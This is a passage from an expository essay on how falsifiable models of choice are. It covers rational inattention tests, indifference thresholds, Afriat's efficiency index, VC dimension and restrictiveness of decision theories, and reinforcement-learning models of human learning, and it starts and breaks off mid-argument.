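The costs cancel in the proof only because K₁ and K₂ are the same in both inequalities. If the cost of looking could depend on the reward at stake, the model would fit any accuracies. Similar freedom weakened the test in a third experiment, where Dean and Neligh varied the initial probability of one state from 50% to 85%. The general model lets the cost of information depend on that probability, so the second condition did not rule out any results. The first condition still applied, and at most 11% of students significantly violated it at any of the four probabilities.

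The conditions also assume that the analyst knows the rewards, since constant rewards with no attention costs would fit any choices.

### A cost with one free number

Applied work often assumes that the penalty for attention is proportional to *mutual information*, the average amount by which looking reduces uncertainty, with uncertainty measured by entropy. The analyst can then adjust only the penalty per unit of information, which makes the model easy to refute. In the experiment with two equally likely states, the model implies that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is proportional to the reward. At 5 points, the students were right about twice as often as they were wrong. At 95 points, 19 times the reward, the odds should have been 2 to the power of 19, or more than 500,000 to 1, but they were 3 to 1.

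Averaging over people with different costs can exaggerate such a failure, so Dean and Neligh also checked each student separately. They made 221 comparisons between pairs of reward levels. Accuracy rose significantly too slowly in 66 of them and too fast in 8.

This cost also implies that people find all states equally easy to tell apart if the payoffs are the same. But in a fourth experiment, students judging whether the number of red balls was above or below a threshold near 50 made more mistakes when the number was close to it. Dean and Neligh then fitted more flexible costs, some of which made similar states harder to distinguish and let accuracy respond more slowly to rewards. These fitted better, but they had chosen them to correct the failures they had just found. A new experiment with the cost function fixed in advance would be a stronger test.

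### Can resource-rational explanations always find a cost?

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, applied the same idea to human thinking in general, proposing that cognition be understood as the best use of limited computational resources. A researcher works out what problem the mind is solving and what limits it faces, derives the best strategy under those limits, and compares it with what people do. An apparent bias may be a sensible way to save effort.

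Bowers and Davis had already criticised related explanations in 2012. They argued that researchers who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner can choose prior beliefs, likelihoods and utilities so freely that their models are often unfalsifiable. According to a summary in *The Bayesian boom*, they thought psychology and neuroscience were full of "just so" stories that could explain almost any behaviour as optimal.

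*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023) describes how supporters can defend a theory against contrary evidence. One theory held that brain activity always stays exactly balanced between order and disorder, which would be best for transmitting and storing information. When evidence showed that the balance was neither constant nor exact, supporters could say that the brain optimally trades off this benefit against others, such as flexibility or stability. A weaker claim is that brain activity simply avoids the extremes of order and disorder.

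In their reply to commentaries published with their article, Lieder and Griffiths said they had never aimed to prove people rational. They accepted that people are not perfectly resource-rational, but defended assuming that they are as a way to discover what the mind is doing and how to improve it. One commentator had objected that researchers sometimes go from using this assumption as a method to claiming that people really are resource-rational.

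An assumption used to infer rewards needs to be falsifiable, even if one used only to generate hypotheses does not. Suppose the employee keeps ordering curry without reading the menu. If reading it takes her a lot of effort, she may prefer another dish. If reading it is easy, she probably likes curry. An analyst who misjudges that effort will also misjudge her rewards.

The critics are right about a single task, where the divergence penalty above already makes any behaviour optimal, but not if the cost must stay the same across tasks. If a student's accuracy reliably fell from 75% to 67% as the reward rose, that would rule out every cost of attention that doesn't depend on the reward. A defender could then add a cost for nervousness when the stakes are high, but this auxiliary assumption would need its own test, such as whether the same student does worse in other high-stakes tasks.

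### Constant and varying indifference thresholds

In the simplest model with an indifference threshold, the employee always takes dish x over dish y if u(x) − u(y) > t, where the threshold t is zero or positive and the same for every pair. If u(x) and u(y) differ by t or less, she may take either dish. Dish x is *strictly preferred* to y when she always takes x over y.

An indifference threshold produces a pattern of preferences called a *semiorder*, which allows for differences too small to notice. The psychologist Duncan Luce introduced the concept in 1956. If three soups have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and the threshold is 1.5, a person may choose either of two soups whose rewards differ by 1, but always chooses the third soup over the first.

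Besides ruling out a dish strictly preferred to itself, a constant threshold imposes two conditions:

- If she strictly prefers a to b and c to d, she must strictly prefer a to d or c to b.
- If she strictly prefers a to b and b to c, then for any fourth dish d, she must strictly prefer a to d or d to c.

The second condition holds because a is ahead of c by more than 2t, so no reward for d can be within t of both. If she always takes curry over soup and soup over salad, but wavers between curry and pasta and between pasta and salad, no constant threshold fits her choices. For a finite number of dishes, some set of rewards and a constant threshold will fit any preferences that meet these conditions.

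If each dish can have its own threshold, which other dishes must exceed to beat it, only the first condition remains. The wavering over pasta would then fit, because the analyst could give pasta a large threshold. If each pair can have its own non-negative threshold, that condition disappears too. A strict preference still requires a higher reward, so the only remaining restriction is that strict preferences can't form a cycle, such as curry over soup, soup over salad and salad over curry. If there is no such cycle, the analyst can order the rewards to match the strict preferences, set the threshold to zero for those pairs and make it very large for all the others. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey, likewise discusses a model of approximate utility maximisation that excludes only cycles of strict preference.

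Four dishes make six pairs. For each pair, she may strictly prefer one dish, strictly prefer the other or be indifferent, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible patterns.

| Threshold | Patterns that fit, out of 729 |
|---|---|
| Zero | 75 |
| Constant, zero or positive | 183 |
| One for each dish, zero or positive | 207 |
| One for each pair, zero or positive | 543 |
| Any sign, for each pair and direction | 729 |

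In the last row, a threshold can be negative, so she can strictly prefer a dish with a lower reward. If curry has a reward of 2 and salad 0 but she always takes salad, the analyst sets the threshold for salad over curry to −3 and the threshold for curry over salad to 3. The negative threshold is a bonus for salad, like the pair terms added to the Bradley-Terry model. If thresholds of any sign can also change with the menu or the day, they can reproduce every choice she makes.

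Even the stricter versions need data that distinguish a strict preference from wavering. With five observations per pair, someone who picks at random between two dishes will pick the same one all five times in 1 in 16 cases.

### Afriat's efficiency index

Purchases can reveal more than choices between pairs because prices show how much the buyer gave up. If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, economists say she has revealed a preference for the first. The preference is strict if the other bundle was cheaper. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids cycles of revealed preferences that include a strict one. Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that always favours having more explains them all. According to *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention*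 (2021), *no improving attention cycles* is a special case of GARP.

Suppose the employee has 12 canteen credits a week to spend on curry and soup. In the first week curry costs 2 credits and soup 1, and she buys five curries and two soups. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys two curries and five soups. Each week she could have bought the other week's meals for 9 credits. She has therefore revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which violates GARP.

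People make small mistakes, so a test that fails them for wasting one credit would be too strict. In 1973 Afriat proposed a tolerance, a number e between 0 and 1. With this tolerance, a purchase reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle costs no more than a fraction e of what the buyer spent. Afriat's *efficiency index* is the highest e at which the violations disappear, and it is 1 if the purchases satisfy GARP. For the employee it is 0.75, because each alternative cost 9 of her 12 credits.

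The tolerance works like an indifference threshold measured in money. If the analyst can lower e until the data pass, the model can't fail, because at e = 0 no purchase counts as evidence that the buyer preferred it to a bundle that costs money. Setting a minimum e in advance, often 0.95, makes the model falsifiable, but how demanding the test is depends on the prices and budgets.

In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring this by calculating how often a person who chose at random from each budget would violate GARP. Suppose a random buyer in the canteen spends all 12 credits each week, with every division between curry and soup equally likely and fractions of a portion allowed. She violates GARP only if she buys more than four curries in the first week and more than four soups in the second. Each of these has a probability of one third, so she passes eight times out of nine. A perfect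 score over these two weeks would therefore be almost no evidence against random choice. About 97% of random buyers would score at least 0.75, so the employee did worse than nearly all of them. If each week's prices came up ten times, 97% of random buyers would violate GARP.

Choi and colleagues made the same comparison with the index itself in a 2007 experiment. Participants divided money between two risky assets under fifty different budgets, and most scored far higher than simulated random choosers typically did. Because so many of the budgets crossed, high scores were good evidence that people had not chosen at random.

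But random choice is only one alternative to choosing by reward. An employee who always ticks the first box on the order form buys only curry as long as curry is listed first. Her purchases satisfy GARP at any prices, so she scores 1, the same as someone who loves curry. The canteen could tell them apart by listing soup first.

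## Flexible theories of risky and uncertain choice

Bronars calculated how often a person who chose at random would pass one particular test. Economists now have more general measures of how much behaviour a theory could accommodate, and they have applied many of them to theories of gambling and investment. These theories are suitable for such measurement because economists deliberately loosened them. Under *expected utility theory*, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total. Experimenters found choices that break this rule, and theorists responded with more general rules that permit them. Since a more general rule fits at least as much as the original, its success with these choices is weak evidence that it is right.

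### Questionnaires that no answers could refute

In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) imagine a dispute between Alice, a theorist, and Bob, a journal editor. Alice writes a questionnaire of k choices, each between two options, but can't tamper with the subject's answers. She then reports that her theory explains every answer. Bob suspects that she picked questions for which her theory could explain any set of answers.

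A theory *shatters* a questionnaire of k two-option questions if it can explain all 2^k possible sets of answers. The theory's *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* is the length of the longest questionnaire it can shatter. If Alice's questionnaire is longer than that, Bob knows that some set of answers would have refuted her theory, whichever questions she chose.

Suppose the canteen sells curry at many levels of spice. Alice's theory is that the employee has an ideal level and likes the curry less and less as it gets milder or hotter than that. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. One choice can't refute the theory, but two can. If the employee picks level 1 over level 2, her ideal must be below 2, but if she also picks level 4 over level 3, it must be above 3.

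Basu and Echenique use single-peaked preferences as an example of a theory with a finite VC dimension, and argue that the theory cannot shatter any pair of questions. Their argument works when the two questions cover separate ranges of spice, but it fails when one range lies inside the other. Suppose Alice asks about 1 versus 4 and about 2 versus 3. If the employee picks 1 and 3, her ideal could be 3, and she could dislike very hot curry so much that she prefers level 1 to level 4. The theory can also explain the other three sets of answers.

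Alice can make such a questionnaire as long as she likes. With levels 1 to 20, she asks about 1 versus 20, 2 versus 19, and so on down to 10 versus 11. To explain the answers, she gives the innermost pair the highest utilities, the next pair the next highest, and so on outwards. Within each pair, she gives the chosen level slightly higher utility than the other. Utility then rises to one peak and falls after it, so the theory fits any answers. On a continuous scale of spice, its VC dimension is therefore infinite. A stricter theory, in which the employee always takes the level nearest her ideal, has a VC dimension of 1, because each answer depends only on whether that ideal is above or below the midpoint of the two levels.

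The error affects only an illustration, but correcting it clarifies what an infinite VC dimension means. The theory of single-peaked preferences is falsifiable, since picking 1 over 2 and 4 over 3 refutes it. But Bob can't rely on the length of Alice's questionnaire and has to look at the questions.

### Three theories of unknown probabilities

Basu and Echenique's main results concern choice under *uncertainty*, where nobody tells the chooser the probabilities. An *act* pays some amount in each *state* of the world. Under expected utility, the chooser has her own probability for each state, and the analyst infers these probabilities from her choices.

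Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no probabilities can explain. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that they think red is more likely than black. The second implies the opposite, because yellow appears in both bets.

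Two more flexible theories allow both preferences:

- *Max-min expected utility*: the chooser has a whole set of probability distributions in mind and judges each act by its worst expected value. If she considers every mix possible, a bet on black might have no chance of winning, while a bet on red wins a third of the time. "Black or yellow" wins two thirds of the time whatever the mix, while "red or yellow" might win only a third.
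- *Choquet expected utility*: the chooser gives each event a weight, but the weights don't have to add up as probabilities do. Adding states to an event must not lower its weight.

The table shows how many choices guarantee that some answers would refute the theory, however Alice designs the questionnaire.

| Theory | Choices needed, 10 states | Choices needed, 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 11 | 21 |
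| Choquet expected utility | more than 250 | more than 180,000 |
| Max-min expected utility | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Expected utility needs so few questions because each answer depends only on how much the two acts differ in each state. With ten states, these differences form a list of ten numbers. Among any eleven such lists, at least one is a weighted sum of the others, so some combinations of answers to the other questions determine the answer to that one.

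Choquet expected utility is far more flexible. Suppose there are ten states, and Alice offers bets that pay 1 if any of five named states occurs, each against a sure 0.5. There are 252 such groups of five. No group contains another, so the theory lets each have its own weight between 0 and 1, and Alice can explain any answers to all 252 questions. Basu and Echenique also show that this flexibility is limited, since the VC dimension with n states is at most 2^n + 1, which is 1,025 for ten states.

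With two states, the set of distributions in max-min expected utility is a range of probabilities, which two numbers describe, and the VC dimension is 2. With three states, the set can be any convex shape inside a triangle, including a polygon with any number of corners. Alice can write a separate question to detect each corner, so the theory can shatter arbitrarily large sets of questions and its VC dimension is infinite. If she limits the number of corners in advance, the VC dimension is finite.

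Basu and Echenique assume that the chooser is *risk-neutral*, so her reward is proportional to the money she receives and only her beliefs are free. If the analyst could also adjust how reward depends on money, the theories would be even harder to refute. Restricting beliefs to a formula with a few parameters would make the theories easier to refute. The figures also count only choices between two options. One choice from a very large menu could reveal much more, because it compares the chosen option with every rejected one.

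### From shattering to overfitting

The VC dimension also determines how much data an analyst needs to avoid overfitting. Suppose the analyst sees a person's answers to n randomly drawn questions, finds a preference within the theory that matches them all, and uses it to predict her next answers. Basu and Echenique call the theory *learnable* if enough data makes the error rate fall below any chosen ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold whichever of the theory's preferences the person has and however the questions are distributed. A theory is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of choices needed grows in proportion to

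(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ten states, the VC dimension of Choquet expected utility is between 252 and 1,025. At δ = 0.05, it therefore requires between 20 and 80 times as many choices as expected utility for the same guarantee. For max-min expected utility with three or more states, no amount of data provides such a guarantee, so a preference that matches every choice so far may still predict badly.

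These are worst-case results. An analyst who controls the questions, or who studies someone with simple beliefs, may need far less data. The guarantee also assumes that the person follows the theory without error, unlike the noisy choosers in earlier sections. In a follow-up paper, Basu showed that a finite VC dimension is also enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population whose choices vary at random.

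### Restrictiveness and completeness

Alice's questionnaires are the ones most favourable to her theory, and researchers may never use similar ones. Fudenberg and colleagues instead start with the questions from a real experiment and measure how closely a theory fits hypothetical answers to them (*How Flexible is that Functional Form*, draft 2020, published 2026).

A *prediction rule* f gives a predicted outcome for every question, and a theory consists of all the rules that its parameters can produce. The analyst chooses an *eligible set* of hypothetical rules, a measure d of the discrepancy between two rules, and a simple *baseline* rule that any sensible theory should beat. *Restrictiveness* is

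r = average of d(theory, f) / average of d(baseline, f)

where both averages run over rules f drawn uniformly from the eligible set, and d(theory, f) is the discrepancy between f and the closest rule the theory can produce. To calculate it, the analyst draws a hypothetical rule, fits the theory to it, records the remaining error and the baseline's error, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the baseline is a special case of the theory, r lies between 0 and 1. A theory with r = 0 fits everything in the eligible set, and a theory with r = 1 fits hypothetical data no better than the baseline does.

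*Completeness* measures performance on real data:

κ = (baseline's error − theory's error) / (baseline's error − smallest possible error)

The smallest possible error is usually above zero because different people answer the same question differently. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the errors on held-out data. They prefer theories that score highly on both completeness and restrictiveness. If one theory is more complete and another more restrictive, they leave the choice to the analyst.

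### Cumulative prospect theory

Their main example concerns *risk*, where the chooser knows the probabilities. A lottery pays the larger of two prizes with probability p and the smaller one otherwise. Its *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount that the person considers equally good. Under *cumulative prospect theory*, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, people distort both money and probabilities. For lotteries over gains, the version that Fudenberg and colleagues tested has three free parameters, α, γ and δ:

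v(z) = z^α

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

v(certainty equivalent) = w(p) × v(larger prize) + (1 − w(p)) × v(smaller prize)

Here v is the reward for money, and w is the weight that the person gives to the larger prize. The formula for w amounts to raising the odds of winning to the power γ and multiplying the result by δ. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 1, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3, so a 10% chance counts as 25%, and a 90% chance counts as 75%. If α is 1, a 10% chance of 100 is worth 25 to her, and a 90% chance is worth 75.

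Choices over some lotteries don't determine both the reward function and the probability weights. Suppose someone's certainty equivalent for a 10% chance of 100, and otherwise nothing, is 25. She might value money in proportion to its amount and treat 10% as 25%. Or α might be 0.5, so that the reward for 100 is 10, and she might treat 10% as 50%, which gives a reward of 5 and the same certainty equivalent. If we raise the smaller prize from 0 to 36, the first account predicts a certainty equivalent of 52 and the second predicts 64, so this lottery distinguishes them. An analyst couldn't detect the original ambiguity from restrictiveness or completeness, because Fudenberg and colleagues define both by how well the theory fits, whether or not the data determine its parameters.

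The data come from an experiment by Bruhin and colleagues, in which 179 people gave certainty equivalents for 25 lotteries over gains. Fudenberg and colleagues predicted the average answer for each lottery and used the lottery's expected value as the baseline. The eligible set contained every rule whose certainty equivalent lay between the two prizes and rose if either prize or the chance of the larger one rose. Economists call the second condition *monotonicity with respect to first-order stochastic dominance*.

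Cumulative prospect theory had a completeness of 0.95 and a restrictiveness of 0.28 (0.29 in the 2020 draft). In the draft's calculation, the average squared error was 98.32 for the baseline and 63.75 for the theory, and the smallest possible was 61.87. The theory therefore achieved 34.57 of a possible 36.45 reduction in error. The table compares the theory with four others from the published version.

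| Theory | Free parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory (lotteries) | 3 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Disappointment aversion (lotteries) | 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Cognitive hierarchy (games) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Logit level-1 (games) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Logit cognitive hierarchy (games) | 2 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The last three theories predict how people play 466 games when they first see them. In *logit level-1*, players assume that their opponent chooses at random and respond by the logistic rule. In a *cognitive hierarchy*, players differ in how many steps of reasoning they take about each other.

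Fudenberg and colleagues measured error in the same way for real and random data, so 1 − r can be compared directly with completeness. Cumulative prospect theory removed 72% of the baseline's error on random data and 95% on real data. Much of its close fit would therefore have occurred whatever people had answered, provided they preferred better lotteries. Logit level-1 removed only 3% on random data but 73% on real data, so its fit, though less close, is much better evidence for the theory. Disappointment aversion removed 53% on random data and 27% on real data, which means it describes people worse than it describes typical random answers.

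*Disappointment aversion*, proposed by Faruk Gul in 1991, gives extra weight to outcomes worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent. For lotteries with two prizes, its formula divides the odds of winning by 1 + η, where η measures the aversion. This is prospect theory's formula with γ fixed at 1 and δ = 1/(1 + η). With γ fixed at 1, a person can overweight all probabilities or underweight them all, but cannot overweight small ones and underweight large ones. Freeing γ raises completeness from 0.27 to 0.95 and lowers restrictiveness by 0.19.

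The 2020 draft also tested prospect theory with only its two probability-weighting parameters free, so that reward is proportional to money. That version had a completeness of 0.91 and a restrictiveness of 0.49. It has as many parameters as disappointment aversion and is about equally restrictive, yet it fits real people's choices far better. Freeing α as well added only 0.04 to completeness and lowered restrictiveness by 0.20. This matters to an analyst who wants to learn the reward for money, because α is the parameter that describes that reward, and it contributes little to the theory's predictive success.

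### How the measures disagree

Counting parameters is the simplest measure of flexibility, and it sometimes agrees with restrictiveness. Fudenberg and colleagues used linear regressions to predict how many households in each of 43 Indian villages would take up microfinance. Each added variable lowered restrictiveness by about 0.024, or 1/42, whatever the variable was. Outside linear models, parameter counts can be misleading. In the table, logit cognitive hierarchy has twice as many parameters as logit level-1 but the same restrictiveness. Basu and Echenique point out that a theory with one parameter can have an infinite VC dimension. The textbook example is a sine wave with adjustable frequency, which can be made to pass above or below zero at any number of suitably placed points.

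Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991 to measure a theory's *area*, the fraction of possible data sets that it fits exactly, and to score the theory by the share of real subjects whose choices it fits minus the area. In the canteen with two weekly budgets, a random buyer satisfied the revealed-preference axiom eight times out of nine, so the area is 0.89. Even if every real buyer passed, the theory would score only 0.11. With ten repetitions of each week's prices, only 3% of random buyers passed, so the theory would score 0.97 if every real buyer passed.

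A theory can be very restrictive by area but very flexible by VC dimension. Single-peaked preferences have infinite VC dimension on a continuous scale, yet only 512 of the roughly 3.6 million possible rankings of ten spice levels are single-peaked. Alice's nested questions are an unusual selection. If she asked about all 45 pairs of levels, almost any set of answers would refute the theory.

Selten's measure also doesn't account for how close the forbidden outcomes are to permitted ones. Suppose one theory of the canteen is that a larger share of diners choose soup on cold days than on warm days. A second theory divides all possible pairs of warm-day and cold-day shares into a fine checkerboard and permits only the black squares. Each theory permits half of the possible pairs, so their areas are equal. But every pair that the second theory forbids is very close to one that it permits. In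 an example with this structure, Fudenberg and colleagues calculated a restrictiveness of 0.30 for the ordering theory and about 0.02 for the checkerboard.

Selten's area measure is even less useful for theories with a formula. A theory with three parameters covers only a three-dimensional surface in the 25-dimensional space of possible certainty equivalents, and that surface has zero volume. Einsiedler (2026) observes in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that the measure therefore gives every such theory the maximum score for restrictiveness, no matter how close the surface comes to most data.

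Cross-validation estimates which fitted theory predicts best given the data available. In the 2020 draft, prospect theory did better with all three parameters than with only the two weighting parameters, by 0.95 to 0.91. With few observations, the two-parameter version might have done better. Restrictiveness and the VC dimension don't depend on the number of observations or on people's answers. Complexity scores such as BIC combine fit and a parameter count into one number, whereas completeness and restrictiveness measure fit and flexibility separately. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) recommends judging an added parameter by how much it raises completeness relative to how much it lowers restrictiveness.

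### Choosing the hypothetical data

A theory's restrictiveness depends on the set of questions and the eligible set. Prospect theory's restrictiveness was 0.28 on lotteries with two prizes, 0.57 on a set with three and 0.83 on a set with six. Its success with two-prize lotteries is therefore weaker evidence than the same success with six prizes would be.

Fudenberg and colleagues draw uniformly from the eligible set partly to prevent analysts from picking a distribution that suits them. When they tried slightly different distributions, prospect theory scored between 0.27 and 0.32. Dropping the dominance condition raised its score only from 0.28 to 0.29, because the baseline's error grew along with the theory's.

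The scores for games warrant more caution. The eligible set required only that players choose a clearly bad action no more than a third of the time and a clearly best action at least a third of the time. Random play that meets these weak conditions has almost no pattern across 466 games, so a theory with one or two parameters could hardly fit it. When Fudenberg and colleagues tightened the conditions, the lowest score was still 0.89, which makes the finding more convincing. But logit cognitive hierarchy scored 0.82 in the draft and 0.97 in the published version. The draft averaged the ratio of errors across data sets, while the published version divides one average error by the other, which may explain part of the change. A difference of a few hundredths between theories therefore deserves little weight.

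*A Random Rule Model* (2026) generates hypothetical data differently, by shuffling the observed choice frequencies among the menus, and then measures how well each model fits the result. The shuffled data contain the same numbers as the real data, but any connection between the menus and the choices is accidental.

Computer scientists use pure noise for a similar purpose. *Rademacher complexity* measures how well a theory can match answers decided by coin flips. If each answer is coded as +1 or −1, it is

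average over coin flips of [the largest value, among the theory's rules f, of (1/n) × Σ (coin flip i × f's answer to question i)]

A theory that shatters the questionnaire scores 1, because for any sequence of coin flips, one of its rules matches every flip. Ellis and Neff (2026), in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness*, proved that this score is essentially one minus the theory's restrictiveness, or average error on hypothetical data, when the data are coin flips and fit is measured by correlation. Restrictiveness is more general because the analyst can choose more realistic data.

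The source of the hypothetical data matters because noise cannot separate some theories that clearly differ. As the number of questions grows, the Rademacher complexity of every theory with a finite VC dimension falls to zero. Expected utility and Choquet expected utility therefore both look fully restrictive, even though only Choquet expected utility permits Ellsberg's choices. Ellis and Neff address this by drawing the hypothetical data from the choices that Choquet expected utility allows. Choquet expected utility then fits all of the data, while expected utility does not.

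Rademacher complexity is useful because of its connection to overfitting, but that connection may not hold with realistic data. Ellis and Neff recover part of it by assuming, among other conditions, that neither the theory's predictions nor the hypothetical data ever fall as some feature of the question increases, such as the chance of winning the larger prize. A version of restrictiveness then limits how much lower a theory's error can be in the sample than in the population, on average across samples. This limit is lower for more restrictive theories.

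The analyst also has to decide how to measure error, which Fudenberg, Gao and You treat as a substantive decision in *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings*. They also found that theories look more restrictive when evaluated on a continuum of questions than on a finite set.

### Typical parameters and neglected violations

Einsiedler objects that restrictiveness is measured using a theory's best-fitting parameters, whereas economists who use prospect theory expect γ to be well below 1 and α to be close to 1. Answers consistent with γ = 1 and α = 0.2 would fit the formula but surprise those economists.

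She therefore represents a theory by its formula and a probability distribution over its parameters, which she calibrated on a meta-analysis of earlier studies. She draws parameters from this distribution instead of fitting them to the data. On the certainty equivalents from Bruhin and colleagues' experiment, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, expected utility kept 85%, and disappointment aversion kept only 3%. Typical parameter values excluded most of what the formulas allowed, although the formulas alone excluded little. Prospect theory became about as restrictive as disappointment aversion while predicting far better, so the apparent trade-off between restrictiveness and completeness disappeared.

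This is a stronger defence of prospect theory than its 95% fit, because people's answers could easily have contradicted parameters chosen beforehand. The defence depends on which earlier studies count as the literature. If those studies used similar lotteries, the test shows only that the parameters carry over to similar questions. Einsiedler also found that the literature's parameters fit losses less well than gains.

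Another criticism is of the assumptions all these theories share, that preferences are consistent and favour better lotteries. Expected utility adds an *independence axiom*, which requires, roughly, that mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change which of them a person prefers. Prospect theory and disappointment aversion relax independence but keep the other assumptions. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, tested all these theories together by asking each participant to divide a budget among three assets, 50 times at different prices. Each asset paid out in one of three equally likely states. They scored each set of choices with a version of Afriat's efficiency index.

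| Requirement on choices | Participants scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Some consistent preference for more money | 63.1% |
| Also respects stochastic dominance | 28.0% |
| Also fits expected utility | 16.1% |

At this threshold, 72% of participants failed a requirement that prospect theory shares with expected utility. About 12% met that requirement but failed expected utility, so relaxing independence could have helped explain only this group. For 85% of participants, the departure from consistency and dominance was larger than the further departure from expected utility.

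The index measures a violation by how much money it wastes, so even a systematic violation of independence counts as small if it wastes little. Dividing a budget among assets is also a different task from stating a certainty equivalent, and Fudenberg and colleagues predicted averages across people, which may satisfy dominance even when many individuals' choices violate it. Still, the results suggest that economists have added much of the flexibility in their models in the wrong place. Changing γ can let a model predict that someone will value a 10% chance as if it were 25%, but no value of γ lets it predict that she will prefer a lottery that is worse in every respect.

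## Reinforcement-learning models of human choices

The theories of risky choice in the last section describe people who already know what each option might yield. In many psychology experiments, people have to learn this by trying the options, often hundreds of times. The standard model of this learning comes from *reinforcement learning*, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards by trial and error. The experimenter decides what counts as a reward, such as a point or a coin. The analyst then fits parameters for how quickly each person learns and how consistently she acts on what she has learned.

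### A learning rule and a choice rule

Suppose the canteen hires a new cook, whose curry and soup are sometimes good (r = 1) and sometimes bad (r = 0). The employee's value Q for each dish is her current estimate of how good it will be. After each meal she updates the value of the dish she ate:

new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

The difference r − old Q is the *prediction error*. The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error by which she corrects her estimate. If α is 1, only her last experience of a dish counts. She chooses by the logistic rule, with an extra parameter β for how strongly the values influence her choice:

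P(curry) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q of curry − Q of soup)))

When β is low, her choices are noisy. With more than two options, the rule is called *softmax*, and each option's probability is proportional to e^(βQ).

This model is falsifiable. If her latest curry had been good instead of bad, the log-odds of her ordering curry again would be higher by βα. The same change to the curry before that would raise them by βα(1 − α), and to the one before that, by βα(1 − α)². These three effects depend on only two parameters, so the ratio of the third to the second must equal the ratio of the second to the first. Older meals add further restrictions.

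Even if α can change after every meal, a bad curry can never raise the value of curry, so it can't make her more likely to order curry next time as long as β stays the same. This restriction no longer holds if the analyst adds a bonus for repeating the last choice.

We can't infer from her choices how much she cares about good food, because doubling all the rewards and starting values while halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. If her choices respond weakly to the cooking, she may care little about it or may choose carelessly.

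### A fast, noisy learner and a slow, careful one

The learning rate and the noise can also be hard to separate. The table shows how likely two people are to choose curry after the same meals. Both start with a value of 0.5 for each dish. The second person (α = 0.4, β = 2.5) learns twice as fast as the first (α = 0.2, β = 5) and chooses more noisily.

| Latest meal | Slow and careful | Fast and noisy |
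|---|---|---|
| Good curry | 62% | 62% |
| Bad soup | 73% | 73% |
| Good curry | 80% | 79% |
| Bad curry | 67% | 62% |
| Good curry | 76% | 73% |

The product βα is 1 for both people, so a dish's latest outcome affects them equally. The slow learner remembers more of the earlier outcomes. The one before the latest counts 0.8 times as much as the latest for the slow learner and 0.6 times as much for the fast one. The largest gap in the table is about five percentage points, and an analyst would need to observe that choice about 300 times for the gap to reach two standard errors.

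Consistent outcomes distinguish the two learners much better. After ten good curries and ten bad soups, the careful learner chooses curry 99% of the time and the noisy one 92%. The parameters are therefore identifiable in principle, but how well an experiment measures them depends on the outcomes people see.

Different models can likewise predict the same choices. Suppose β is 5 and both dishes start with a value of 0.5. In one model, the employee learns equally from good and bad meals (α = 0.2), and the log-odds of choosing the dish she ate last are 0.5 higher. In the other, she has no such bonus and learns at a rate of 0.4 from good meals and nothing from bad ones. Both models predict that she will choose curry 73% of the time after one good curry and 50% after one bad one. Collins (2025) warns in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* that researchers can mistake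 a tendency to repeat choices for unequal learning from good and bad outcomes. Remembering recent outcomes can also look like a high learning rate.

### Recovery tests and complexity scores

To fit such a model, the analyst usually looks for the parameters with the highest *likelihood*, the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence of choices. Parameter recovery tests whether the experiment can measure those parameters, by fitting the model to simulated people whose true parameters are known. If the fitted learning rates are only weakly related to the true ones, the experiment may be too short, or errors in α and β may be compensating for each other. Because the simulated people all learn in the way the model assumes, recovery can be perfect even if real people learn in some other way.

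*Model recovery* applies the same idea to a set of competing models. The analyst simulates choices from each model, fits all the models to each simulated data set, and counts how often the comparison selects the model that produced the data. This would show whether an experiment can distinguish the repetition bonus from unequal learning. It provides no information about models that nobody thought to include.

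Analysts usually compare models by a score that penalises extra parameters. The two most common are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of choices and L is the highest likelihood the model can reach. Lower scores are better. Suppose an analyst has 200 choices, and adding a separate learning rate for bad meals raises ln L by 2, which lowers the fit term in both scores by 4. The extra parameter also adds 2 to AIC and ln 200, about 5.3, to BIC, so AIC is lower with the parameter and BIC is lower without it. AIC is designed to select the model that will best predict new data, while BIC approximates how strongly the data support each model once its flexibility is taken into account.

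Model recovery can help the analyst choose between AIC and BIC. When Collins simulated data from her candidate models, BIC penalised complexity too heavily, so she used AIC. Both scores only rank the candidates, so some model gets the best score even if all of them are badly wrong.

### Simulating the winning model

Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, argue that analysts should also test the best-scoring model by simulating it from scratch with its fitted parameters. If the simulation doesn't produce the behaviour the experiment was designed to explain, analysts should reject the model, whatever its score.

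They illustrate this with a simulated person who chooses between two symbols. One symbol pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 15 trials they swap. The simulated person learns at a rate of 0.1, with random noise added to her values. Palminteri and colleagues fitted two crude models to her choices, each with one free parameter:

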